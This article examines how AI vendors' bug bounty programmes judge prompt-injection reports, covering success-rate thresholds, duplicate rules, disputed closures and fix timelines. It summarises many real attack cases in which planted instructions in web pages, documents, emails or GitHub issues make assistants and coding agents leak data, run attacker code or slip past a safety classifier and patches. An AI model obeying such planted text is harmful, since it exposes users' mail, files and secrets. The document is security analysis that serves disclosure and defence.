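The OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty requires hijacks of someone else's agent to succeed at least 50% of the time. The programme pays up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible issue with clear recommended mitigations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

OpenAI's announcement does not say how many attempts to make, which matters when an attack is close to the threshold. Suppose the triager makes ten independent attempts and counts five or more successes as a pass. An attack that works 40% of the time would pass in 37% of such trials, and one that works 60% of the time would fail in 17% of them. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 50, the 40% attack would pass only about 3% of the time, but few triagers will want to run it that many times.

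An attack with an 8% success rate fails the 50% condition, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92^50). An attacker who sends the message to 10,000 people with equally vulnerable assistants can expect about 800 victims, and criminals who send bulk email already accept much higher failure rates.

Google says its staff sometimes cannot reproduce an attack even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. They then cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour happens only about once in a hundred attempts. If it does happen at that rate, a triager who makes 20 independent attempts has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance would take 299 attempts.

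Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt does not affect another. These assumptions often don't hold for real products. Google notes that closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and that an issue may disappear and come back as the company changes a model's tuning. If the attack has stopped working on the day the triager tests it, all 20 attempts will fail, and so would another 200 that day.

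The attacker's odds also depend on why the attack sometimes fails. If the 8% attack always works on 8% of mailboxes and never on the rest, perhaps because of what else they contain, sending 50 messages to one randomly chosen mailbox gives only an 8% chance of success. Sending one message to each of 50 randomly chosen mailboxes still gives about a 98% chance of at least one success. A triager cannot tell from a single success rate whether results vary between mailboxes or between attempts on the same mailbox.

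Microsoft asks researchers for the conversation ID of the attack, which presumably lets its engineers examine the original exchange even if they cannot reproduce it. In 2024 Google said it would look for ways to collect the information it needs to reproduce such attacks while protecting users' privacy. Neither measure establishes how often an attack works, but a record of one success can confirm that it worked at least once.

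Vendors have a good reason to want reports that show an attack succeeding more than once, because engineers need to know whether their fix has worked. If an attack succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 20 failures after a fix are very weak evidence that it worked, because the same result would occur 82% of the time with no fix. Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, two Google employees, say in their 2026 conference poster *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)* that the company has learned how to structure its programme to give product teams "actionable information". Those teams can do little with an attack that nobody can trigger reliably.

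OpenAI defends its demand for a discrete fix on similar grounds. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying that it rewards bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". This is a fair answer to a report that only asks for a more careful model, but outsiders are poorly placed to design a fix because they cannot see how the product works inside.

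A fixed threshold is easy to administer, and it shifts work from triagers to researchers, who can often make an attack more reliable. But a 50% success rate is a lot to require of an attack that anyone can send to thousands of people. A vendor could lower the threshold as the potential harm rises, accepting an attack that steals a mailbox 5% of the time but rejecting one that produces a rude reply at the same rate. It could also accept a lower rate if the researcher supplied logs of a few hundred attempts on test accounts, although some programmes restrict heavy automated testing.

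### Novelty: who reported it first

Bug bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, a policy Google calls "First in, best dressed" in its general rules. A later report of the same flaw is a duplicate and normally earns nothing, even if the second researcher worked independently. Microsoft's December 2024 rules gave the bounty to the first submission but also allowed a further payment, called a differential, for a duplicate that contained new information. Under its security bounty, OpenAI promises credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability, but only if the report leads to a code or configuration change.

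The first outsider to report a flaw can also earn nothing if the vendor closes the report as a known issue. Some vendors publish lists of known issues, which spare researchers the effort of writing a report. Google, for example, has listed data exfiltration and code execution through prompt injection in its coding tool Antigravity (Willison, 2025). Microsoft's exclusion for patterns it is already investigating can also leave a researcher without a reward, but researchers have no list of those patterns to check.

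Rules about duplicate reports suit a faulty line of code better than a weakness that attackers can exploit with endless wordings. Google says that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and that it is hard to write rules about duplicate jailbreaks that respect its "first reporter wins" approach. Prompt injection raises the same difficulty.

One experiment shows how misleading a count of wordings can be. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes the work, by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another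 to resist RL-Hammer's, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

The larger collection gave worse protection. At its worst, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks followed the injection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers attribute this partly to the tools' tendency to reuse a trick that worked, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

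A bounty programme that treated each wording as new would pay for thousands of near-copies. It could instead count techniques, as the same researchers did with a system that rewards an attack tool for finding a new one. But counting techniques doesn't suit a vendor well either, because the vendor may need to change two different products to address a single technique. For example, two researchers might use the same false claim about a finished task, one to make an assistant forward email and the other to make it unlock a door.

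At the other extreme, a vendor could treat every prompt injection as the same flaw, in which the model follows instructions in text it should only read. It could then close every report after the first as a duplicate of a known issue. This single category may describe the cause accurately, but it is nearly useless for sorting reports because engineers can't tell from it which mailbox, file store or door lock an attacker can reach today.

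The CVE Program prefers to count flaws separately when engineers can fix them independently, which is a better guide. Suppose one researcher plants an instruction in an email and another plants one in a calendar invitation, and both make the assistant send the attacker a confidential thread. If the vendor can stop both attacks by requiring approval for outgoing mail, the second report is probably a duplicate. If it has to repair the email and calendar features separately, the second report describes a new flaw. Researchers cannot see the code and may not know which fix is needed, so they have to trust the vendor's account.

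Vendors have reason to pay only the first person to report a flaw. Paying everyone who reports it would encourage people to share a finding and submit it several times, and the vendor would be spending money on information it already has. Competition to be first with routine findings is growing, according to HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), she cites a 222% rise in valid AI vulnerability reports and says she expects routine findings to earn less.

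A reworded attack sometimes contains information the vendor needs. In the Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH study, attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, even though the researchers had hardened the agents. If a vendor has just blocked one phrasing, a rewording that gets through shows that the fix is incomplete. A triager who closes the new report as a duplicate without checking the attack against the fix will miss this, and a researcher who expects no payment may not report the rewording.

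The novelty test also conflicts with the other two. A researcher whose attack works 8% of the time could report it at once and fail OpenAI's 50% reproducibility condition, or spend two weeks making it more reliable and risk losing the reward to someone faster. Google's general rules reduce this risk by telling researchers to report a potential issue as soon as they discover it, and by letting the reward panel reconsider the amount when new information arrives. OpenAI's condition gives researchers more reason to wait.

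## How vendors closed individual reports, and why

In the first year of Google's AI bounties, about one in six of some 140 reports led to a product change, but that rate is weak evidence about prompt injection. Google noted that many researchers were finding flaws outside the programme's scope, especially jailbreaks. The rate for the remaining reports would be about one in three if half of the 140 described excluded jailbreaks, and near one in six if hardly any did. The rate of product changes may also differ from the rate of acceptance, because a vendor can accept a report without fixing the flaw, or reject a report and fix the flaw later.

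More recently, Google has counted the reports it paid for at its Tokyo event, and HackerOne has measured the growth in valid AI reports, but neither figure gives an acceptance rate without the number of reports submitted. Calculating a rate for prompt injection would require knowing how many reports each vendor received, how many distinct flaws they described, how many reports the vendor closed for each reason and how many of those closures it reversed.

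Individual cases cannot fill this gap, partly because researchers have more reason to write about a rejection they find absurd than about one they find fair. But the cases contain vendors' actual replies, and some show what the vendor did next.

### Known issues in Google's Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with an agent that can write files and run commands, on 18 November 2025. Researchers began reporting prompt injections almost at once. One of them, who posts as P1njc70r, found that instructions hidden in a code comment or a documentation page could send a developer's data to an attacker. Willison (2025) writes in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that Google classed the reported behaviour as intended.

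Another researcher reported a different flaw on 19 November. A web page could pass off its own text as a privileged message from the Antigravity application, and the agent would obey it. AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) reproduces the researcher's account that the attack worked every time when the text posed as such a message and less often when it didn't. On 20 November, Google marked the report "Intended Behavior" and linked to a known issue.

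That known issue concerned data theft through images in the agent's replies. Blocking the images would not have stopped a web page from impersonating the application, so Google would probably have needed two separate repairs. The CVE Program prefers to count independently fixable flaws separately, and by that standard the second report described a new flaw. The researcher was fairly relaxed about the closure and could see why Google might treat all such attacks as a single risk. A triager could also have objected that the demonstration showed little impact, since the agent only wrote a harmless message to a file and the user had to accept the change. However, users can turn that approval off.

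Google's two labels are hard to reconcile, because intended behaviour doesn't need fixing, yet Google wrote on its page of known issues that its team was working on fixes. Perhaps "Intended Behavior" was the closest status in Google's tracking system for a report of a known issue that Google wouldn't pay for. A researcher who receives that status can't tell whether Google means this or has judged that the product is fine.

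It is also unclear how long Google had known. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in attacks on AI agents, described five weaknesses in the editor, including theft of secrets and execution of an attacker's commands. In *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he writes that Google based Antigravity on code licensed from another company, Windsurf. Rehberger had reported some of the same flaws to Windsurf that May. He adds that Google began listing known issues only after researchers started sending reports.

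If Rehberger is right about the order of events, Google may have learned of some "known" issues from the people it then declined to pay. Google's staff may just as well have found the flaws before release and been slow to publish the list. He guesses that the release caught Google's security team off guard, but says he is speculating as an outsider.

At least one group of researchers never filed a report. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a web page that made Google's Antigravity agent hand over a developer's credentials, and mentions three other ways to steal data. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, did not contact Google before publishing because Google had already acknowledged such risks. Its findings would therefore be missing even from a complete list of the reports Google rejected.

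### Claude's code interpreter: out of scope, then in scope

On 25 October 2025 Rehberger reported an attack on Claude's code interpreter, an isolated environment in which Claude runs programs for the user. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the attack came through a document that the user asked Claude to summarise, and it copied the user's most recent conversation to the attacker's Anthropic account. The interpreter's default network setting permitted the transfer, although Anthropic's documentation described that setting as a balance between functionality and security.

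Rehberger submitted the report through HackerOne and was told an hour later that the issue was "explicitly out of scope" because it concerned model safety. He disagreed, writing, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He considered it a security issue because the leak depended on how Anthropic had configured the network.

On 30 October Anthropic told Rehberger that data theft of this kind was in scope and that the report should have stayed open. He summarized the explanation as "a process hiccup". According to SecurityWeek, he heard this after publishing his findings. The publicity may have prompted Anthropic to look again, although an internal review could have reached the same result in those five days.

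The evidence for both decisions comes mainly from Rehberger, who quotes part of the first reply and paraphrases the second. He doesn't say whether an employee of Anthropic or of HackerOne closed the report. Anthropic's ambiguous policy gave some support for closing it. Whoever did so treated the problem as a model being misled by a malicious document, but five days later Anthropic treated it as an application leaking a user's data.

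Anthropic had handled a very similar report from Rehberger differently that spring. He had hijacked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and leaked data through commands that the agent could run without asking the user. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, he reported the flaw on 26 May, and Anthropic quickly rated it 7.1 on the standard ten-point severity scale and reported a fix on 6 June. The flaw also received a CVE.

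Both attacks exploited a list of items Anthropic had decided were safe, commands in the first case and network addresses in the second. It is hard to think of a principle that would make only the first a security flaw. The difference is much easier to explain if two triagers read an ambiguous policy differently.

Willison (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that in January 2026, after the October report was reclassified, PromptArmor could still use much the same method to extract files from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent.

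### Slack AI and intended behaviour

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in an organisation's Slack workspace. In August 2024 PromptArmor found that someone with an account in the workspace could plant an instruction in a public channel, even one the victim had never joined. If the victim then asked Slack AI about a secret in their own private channel, such as an access key for another service, the answer could include a link that would send the secret to the attacker if the victim clicked it.

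The day-by-day timeline in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* shows that Slack took some trouble over the report. PromptArmor sent it on 14 August. Slack asked for more information the next day and asked another question the day after, and PromptArmor answered both times, with extra videos and screenshots. On 19 August Slack judged the evidence insufficient. It said the information in one video came from a public channel, which every member of the workspace can search, and added, "This is intended behavior."

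Slack's reply was right about public channels, but in the attack PromptArmor described, only the attacker's instruction was in a public channel, and the secret was in a private one. In *10 items tagged “slack”*, Willison took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

Slack's reply suggests that the misunderstanding may have come from Slack AI's citations. Slack wrote that the information was public "as shown in the reference", apparently meaning the source Slack AI had cited. PromptArmor had found these citations unreliable. In one demonstration Slack AI cited the victim's private message but not the attacker's message, and in another it cited the attacker's channel. A triager who trusted a citation to a public channel could easily have concluded that nothing private had leaked.

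PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement, Slack (2024) said that a malicious person with an account in the workspace could "phish users for certain data" in "very limited and specific circumstances". It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* described an apparent reversal by Slack and noted that the statement did not mention exfiltration.

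Slack's statement did not mention the rejection either. It said only that the company had opened an investigation when it became aware of the report. Slack has publicly confirmed the patch, but its reason for closing the report is known only from PromptArmor's quotation.

### Comet and the report with no security impact

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an assistant that can use the user's email and calendar. The security firm LayerX built a link that, once clicked, made the assistant collect data from both and send it to a server LayerX controlled. LayerX reported the attack on 27 August 2025. It says Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable".

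Perplexity told Perrigo (*Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*, 2025) that LayerX's report was poorly worded and that LayerX had not responded to requests for clarification. Perplexity also said that it "later identified the issue independently and patched it", and that nobody had exploited the flaw.

Both accounts could be true. A triager might have seen no impact in a confusing report, asked for details and closed it when none came. But LayerX doesn't mention such a request, and a researcher who has just read "Not Applicable" may not realise that the vendor still wants an answer. The attack is easy to follow in LayerX's published article, but the original report may have been much less clear. Only the correspondence between the two companies could settle who was at fault.

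Perplexity already knew this kind of attack was possible. Before launching Comet, it hired outside testers, who used four prompt-injection techniques to extract private information from Gmail through the browser's assistant (Trail of Bits, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, 2026). The person who triaged LayerX's report may never have seen those results. If they had, they should have looked more closely at even a clumsy report about a hijacked assistant and a mailbox.

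The case also shows why acceptance totals are hard to interpret. Perplexity could count LayerX's report as invalid and its own discovery as an internal success, even though Perplexity says the report was about a real issue, which the company later patched.

### Claude Code working as designed

In August 2026 Rehberger published an attack that ran an attacker's program on a user's computer after the user asked Claude Code to summarise a web page. He tested three variants five times each and reported success rates between 60% and 80%, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. These are rough estimates, because if an attack works in four runs out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 28% to 99%. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive".

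The attack targeted auto mode, in which Claude Code chooses and takes actions without asking for approval. A classifier blocks actions it flags as dangerous. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company regards auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic did not respond when the news site The Register asked for comment, so the public account of its reasoning comes from Rehberger, whose report it had closed.

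This may not be a prompt injection in the strict sense. Willison (2026) first presented it as one in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, then accepted a reader's objection that Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. Instead, the attacker had set up the agent's environment so that a series of sensible-looking steps led to a harmful result. The closure is still relevant because Anthropic's answer would apply equally to an attack that did use planted instructions.

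Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, says Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", a status that usually means a report is useful but calls for no fix. He thinks Anthropic was right, because a classifier can't be expected to catch every attack that a determined person assembles from harmless-looking steps, so protection has to come from the operating system and limits on network access. Rehberger gives users nearly the same advice. He and Anthropic agree about where protection has to come from, and disagree mainly about whether a product that lacks it by default has a flaw.

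Anthropic's public claims about auto mode make its position more awkward. The company had recently made auto mode the default on several plans, after tests that included a controlled study with 1,053 paid participants. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the feature "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure tested.

Auto mode could be safer than a person who clicks "approve" without reading and still fail against a skilled attacker. But a customer who read the announcement would hardly expect Anthropic to describe a stranger's code running on their computer as the product working as designed. Rehberger also observed that in a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the attempt, which is harder to defend as a design choice.

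### Accepted reports, with and without a bounty

A vendor can agree that a flaw is serious, fix it and still pay nothing. On 15 August 2025, the researcher Adam Logue reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, after discussing it with Microsoft's security staff at the DEF CON hacking conference. The attack used a spreadsheet to make Copilot display a fake login button. When a user clicked it, the contents of their recent emails were sent to the attacker.

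Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first, so Logue sent videos. The company confirmed the flaw on 8 September and had fixed it by 26 September, according to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Logue received no reward because the workplace Copilot was outside the bounty's scope "at the time", according to a summary of his own account on daily.dev.

In August 2025, Logue's report passed every technical test that Microsoft applied, and it was ineligible for a bounty only because of the product it concerned. His timing was unlucky. Less than five months after the fix, Microsoft opened a month-long bounty for the same product to participants in a live hacking event. The rules also said that a report outside that bounty's scope might still qualify for payment under a standard award policy.

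Microsoft has also accepted reports from Rehberger, so it does not treat every hijacked assistant as intended behaviour. In 2025 he disclosed a group of flaws in both the workplace and consumer versions of Copilot, and Microsoft patched them and assigned them CVE-2026-24299, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

Payments are harder to match to particular attacks. Google's totals show that it pays for AI flaws, but not which reports it paid for. Rehberger's disclosure notes for the May 2025 Claude Code flaw record a severity rating, a fix and a CVE, but no reward. Unlike a CVE, which creates a public entry, a payment stays private unless the vendor or the researcher discloses it. There is better documentation that the vendor did not pay Logue than that a vendor paid in any of these cases.

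### Design choices and customers' settings

Some closures may reflect real trade-offs between security and usefulness. An agent that asks permission for every action is tiresome to use, and a search assistant that ignores public channels is much less useful. But a vendor that closed a report for this reason would probably keep the behaviour when someone challenged the decision.

Anthropic appears to have stood by its initial decision on auto mode, but vendors were less consistent in the other cases. Slack issued a patch a day after calling the behaviour intended, Anthropic put Rehberger's October report back in scope, and Perplexity says it fixed Comet. Google told researchers that the flaws in Antigravity were intended behaviour, while telling the public that it was working on them.

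Although a vendor might abandon a reasonable trade-off because of bad publicity, a later fix is evidence against any claim that the weakness was inseparable from the feature. In the code interpreter case, Rehberger suggested a narrow fix that would let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This would presumably have preserved the feature's main purpose of running code and installing packages.

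Vendors also rely on customers to configure their products safely and monitor them. Anthropic's documentation for the code interpreter warned that Claude could be tricked into sending information to malicious third parties. It advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if they saw it using data unexpectedly. Antigravity showed users a warning about data theft when they first opened it.

These warnings are accurate, and a developer who ignores them bears some responsibility. But they are a much less convincing reason to close a report about a product's default settings. PromptArmor carried out its Antigravity attack using Google's recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for human review. Google also promoted a screen for managing several agents at once, most of which would be working unattended. It is awkward for a vendor to ask customers to supervise an agent while selling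 it as one that needs no supervision.

In some cases customers had no safe setting to choose. Rehberger found that Antigravity users could switch off individual tools connected through MCP, but could not require the agent to get approval before using one. The code interpreter had a milder version of this problem. Users could disable network access or write their own list of permitted sites, but the default option was called "Package managers only", and few people would have guessed that it also let data reach a stranger's account.

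### Mistakes, workload and money

Triager error explains the Slack and code interpreter closures better than deliberate policy. Slack's reply was about the wrong channel, and Anthropic conceded that its first answer was a mistake. In both cases, the triager seems to have matched the report to a familiar category, public messages at Slack and model safety at Anthropic, without tracing where the data went.

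The Comet case could be another example, but Perplexity blames the report. It made a similar complaint about SquareX, a security company that criticised Comet over a flaw that was not a prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, Perplexity said it could not access SquareX's bug report. Researchers do send bad reports, so two unusable ones may just be bad luck, but the vendor's reporting process may also make it too easy for good findings to get lost.

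Heavy workloads would make such mistakes more likely. Rehberger received an answer within an hour, which could mean that the triager was working quickly through a long queue or thought the rules were clear. Workload is a poor explanation for Slack's conduct, since its staff spent five days on the report, asked questions twice and still misread the attack.

The volume of reports doesn't explain the timing of the disputed closures especially well either. Reports to HackerOne and to Google's open-source programme both surged in the second half of 2026, while most of the disputed closures date from 2024 and 2025. The 140 reports in the first year of Google's AI bounties amount to fewer than three a week, though triagers may have been busy with reports about other products. A surge in reports about a single product is most plausible for Antigravity, because several people found overlapping flaws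 within days of its release. A public list of known issues was a sensible way to deal with them.

Vendors have a financial motive to reject reports, but there is little evidence that money decided these cases. Anthropic seems to have had no bounty at stake in October 2025, because it was still taking security reports through a disclosure policy separate from its paid programme. Microsoft saved money on Logue's report, but it confirmed the flaw first and then openly applied a scope rule. Google's treatment of Antigravity is more open to suspicion, because Google pays nothing for known issues and outsiders cannot check when it first knew about an issue.

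Researchers have commercial interests too. PromptArmor ends its articles with an advertisement for its monitoring service, and a security firm like LayerX gains attention from a frightening demonstration. These interests are a reason to be careful with the researchers' accounts of private correspondence, where each side chooses what to quote. The findings can still be correct, and patches from Slack and Perplexity support them.

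*Training Data Vomit* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, makes the most direct accusation about money. It claims that Google closed more than ten reports about Gemini as "Intended Behavior", threatened a ban, and then quietly fixed the flaw without paying. The reports were not clearly about prompt injection, since they described an overloaded model producing text that the author took to be training data.

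The article is weak evidence even about the case it describes. It combines screenshots with a timeline labelled as fiction, and its account of the repair is inconsistent. In one passage the fix arrives almost immediately after the report, while in another the behaviour fades gradually and has been gone for more than a month. Google has said that flaws can disappear and return as it retunes its models, so the behaviour could have stopped without anyone at Google acting on the report.

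## How long fixes took and what they fixed

After a vendor accepts a report, its users remain exposed until the vendor fixes the flaw. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, by the security firm Tenable, contains one of the fullest public timelines of a fix. Tenable had found that planted instructions could make Google's Gemini assistant send a user's saved information and location to an attacker. It reported the flaw on 16 April 2025, and Google confirmed receipt the next day. Tenable asked for updates twice in May, but Google had none. Google rated the severity on 5 June, paid a bounty on 12 June and announced a fix on 18 June. A day later, Tenable confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

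Google took 63 days to fix the flaw Tenable reported, but it rated the severity only 13 days before the fix. Its engineers may have started work before the rating, because the timeline records only what Google told Tenable. If they didn't, most of the 63 days were spent waiting for a severity rating.

The date of a fix can be uncertain. In 2025 the security company Radware found ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that entered through an email and stole data from the user's Gmail account. Radware (2025) reported it to OpenAI on 18 June. According to Radware's timeline, reproduced in Paganini's *ShadowLeak*, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged the fix only on 3 September. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) puts the fix in September. The wait was about seven weeks if measured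 to when the attack stopped working, or eleven if measured to OpenAI's confirmation. The shorter figure better measures how long users were exposed.

Several other cases involve Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the company's coding agent automatically in response to events in a GitHub project, such as a new "issue", a bug report that almost anyone can file on a public project. RyotaK's *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) describes two flaws in the action. One let outsiders start runs meant for trusted contributors, and the other was in an example configuration that Anthropic had published for people to copy. Either could have given an attacker control of a project's code. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes another flaw, which could expose a project's secrets, and trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* gives the dates for that flaw.

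Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used the same Action to sort its incoming issues. According to Intelligibberish's *Clinejection* (2026), the researcher Adnan Khan publicly disclosed a flaw in that setup after Cline ignored his reports for 40 days.

Two more cases come from the security company Varonis. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that steals emails and files from Microsoft 365 Copilot after one click on a link. Microsoft patched the flaw in early June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. The other case, CoSnitch, affected the consumer Copilot, and its dates come from the United Nations University. Radware also found ZombieAgent, a successor to ShadowLeak. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, and it was public by 8 January, the date of OECD's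 *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

The table adds three cases from earlier sections: Rehberger's 2025 report on Claude Code, Logue's report on the workplace Copilot, and the hidden instructions that spread between Word documents. Both day counts start when the case was reported. Dashes mark missing dates and cases with no known CVE.

| Case | Reported | Acknowledged | Fixed | Published | Days to fix | Days to publication | CVE |
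|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini browsing tool | 16 Apr 2025 | 17 Apr 2025 | 18 Jun 2025 | – | 63 | – | – |
| Claude Code data leak | 26 May 2025 | – | 6 Jun 2025 | – | 11 | – | Yes |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | 18 Jun 2025 | 3 Sep 2025 | Early Aug 2025 | By 18 Sep 2025 | 44–53 | At most 92 | – |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, fake login button | 15 Aug 2025 | 8 Sep 2025 | By 26 Sep 2025 | – | At most 42 | – | – |
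| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | – | – | 16 Dec 2025 | By 8 Jan 2026 | – | – | – |
| Cline issue sorting | About 31 Dec 2025 | None | Open at publication | 9 Feb 2026 | Over 40 | 40 | – |
| Claude Code Action, outsiders' access | 12 Jan 2026 | – | 16 Jan 2026 | 1 Jun 2026 | 4 | 140 | – |
| Claude Code Action, example configuration | 17 Jan 2026 | – | In rounds, Feb–Apr 2026 | 1 Jun 2026 | 74–103 | 135 | – |
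| Claude Code Action, exposed secrets | 29 Apr 2026 | – | 5 May 2026 | 5 Jun 2026 | 6 | 37 | – |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | – | – | Early Jun 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | – | – | CVE-2026-42824 |
| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | Dec 2025 | – | 18 Aug 2026 | 18 Aug 2026 | 230–260 | 230–260 | CVE-2026-24301 |
| Copilot in Word | – | – | Not fully fixed | Jul 2026 | Over 144 | 144 | – |

The range for the example configuration assumes that Anthropic finished its last round of repairs in April.

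### Why the average fix time misleads

Eight of these cases have both a fix and a known wait, and they took roughly 60 days on average. That average leaves out Cline and Word because neither has a date for a complete fix, though one of them had already lasted longer than seven of the eight.

Suppose a vendor receives five reports. It fixes three of them after 30, 60 and 90 days, and the other two are still open at 120 days. The fixed cases average 60 days, but the median for all five is 90, because the two open cases will each take at least 120 days. The average for all five isn't known yet. It would be 84 days if the vendor fixed both open cases today, and it rises each day they stay open.

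If the vendor never fixes those two, its average stays at 60 days. A vendor could even improve its average by abandoning its hardest cases. The average also excludes reports that a vendor closes without a fix.

The median is safer as long as fewer than half of the reports are open. For the ten cases in the table with a known wait, the median is between about 42 and 58 days, depending partly on how long Cline eventually took. For the eight fixed cases, it is between about 34 and 48 days. There are too few cases to predict how long the next fix will take.

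The cases are also not a random sample of reports. Because of coordinated disclosure, the slowest cases are often still private when someone compiles a table. CoSnitch, for example, was still private in July 2026, so a table made then would have omitted it, and the average for the fixed cases would have been roughly 36 days instead of 60.

Quick fixes can also go unrecorded, because a researcher may not bother to write about a dull flaw that the vendor fixed in two days. RyotaK had reported around 50 separate ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system by June 2026, and few of them are likely to get a day-by-day timeline. It is hard to say whether the missing cases were, on the whole, fixed faster or slower than the published ones.

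### What a fix closes

The number of days a fix took also depends on what the vendor was trying to fix. If a stranger's sentence makes the email assistant forward a confidential thread to them, the vendor could add a filter that recognises the sentence, but the stranger could reword it. The vendor could instead stop the assistant from sending mail to unfamiliar addresses. Rewording the sentence wouldn't get around that block, but the assistant might still leak the thread by opening a web link.

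The vendor could also remove a permission, such as access to old threads. Or it could change the underlying design to follow the rule David C favours, which stops the assistant from sending anything while it is reading a stranger's mail. This redesign would probably take the most work and break the most features.

Google had already restricted data leaks from Gemini through images and ordinary links when Tenable found that the browsing tool still let data out. Google fixed the flaw by blocking that route too. Nothing in Tenable's account suggests that Gemini had become better at ignoring planted instructions.

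OpenAI's fixes to ChatGPT followed a similar course. After the ShadowLeak fix, Radware told SecurityWeek that it still saw a "fairly large threat surface". Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, then got past the fix, leaking data one character at a time. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI responded by limiting which links from emails the agent may open. The table lists these as two cases, each with its own fix, but a ChatGPT user with a connected mailbox might reasonably see one problem that OpenAI's August fix had not solved.

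Some fixes block only one route for delivering an injected prompt. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes a link that could deliver an attacker's prompt to ChatGPT as soon as the page loaded. OpenAI added protections against automatic submission, but the same instruction could still arrive in a document or a web page.

Anthropic's four-day fix, the fastest in the table, stopped automated GitHub accounts from starting runs by default. Its Action had trusted all such accounts. The example configuration was much harder to fix because it deliberately let anyone start a run. Anthropic turned off a public summary that could leak secrets, but RyotaK found other ways to extract them. In later rounds, Anthropic checked the agent's commands more strictly, made the Action ignore issues edited after a run began, and removed secrets from the programs that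 Claude Code launches.

Microsoft's finding shows that a sensible fix can leave a similar attack open. Removing the secrets from those launched programs did not stop the attack because the file-reading tool Microsoft exploited did not run as one of them, according to trackr.live. Anthropic fixed this by making the tool refuse to open certain system files.

Anthropic was very quick on individual reports, with fixes taking four and six days. But 113 days passed between RyotaK's first report and the fix for Microsoft's finding, and during that time outsiders kept finding new ways to steal secrets from the same product. Because fix times are counted separately for each report, a vendor that makes many narrow fixes can look faster than one that spends three months on a single broad fix.

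### Repeated bypasses in Claude Code Action

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, tested the limits of narrow fixes more thoroughly. He attacked coding agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were running in their own GitHub projects with settings they shipped or recommended. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that he extracted secrets from Anthropic's GitHub Action in several rounds, and that Anthropic paid him bounties across those rounds.

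Meged says each patch closed the specific hole he had reported. Each patch also showed him which actions Anthropic now considered safe, and so where to look next. By the final round he was recovering secrets without the agent connecting to any server he controlled, which made the theft much harder to notice.

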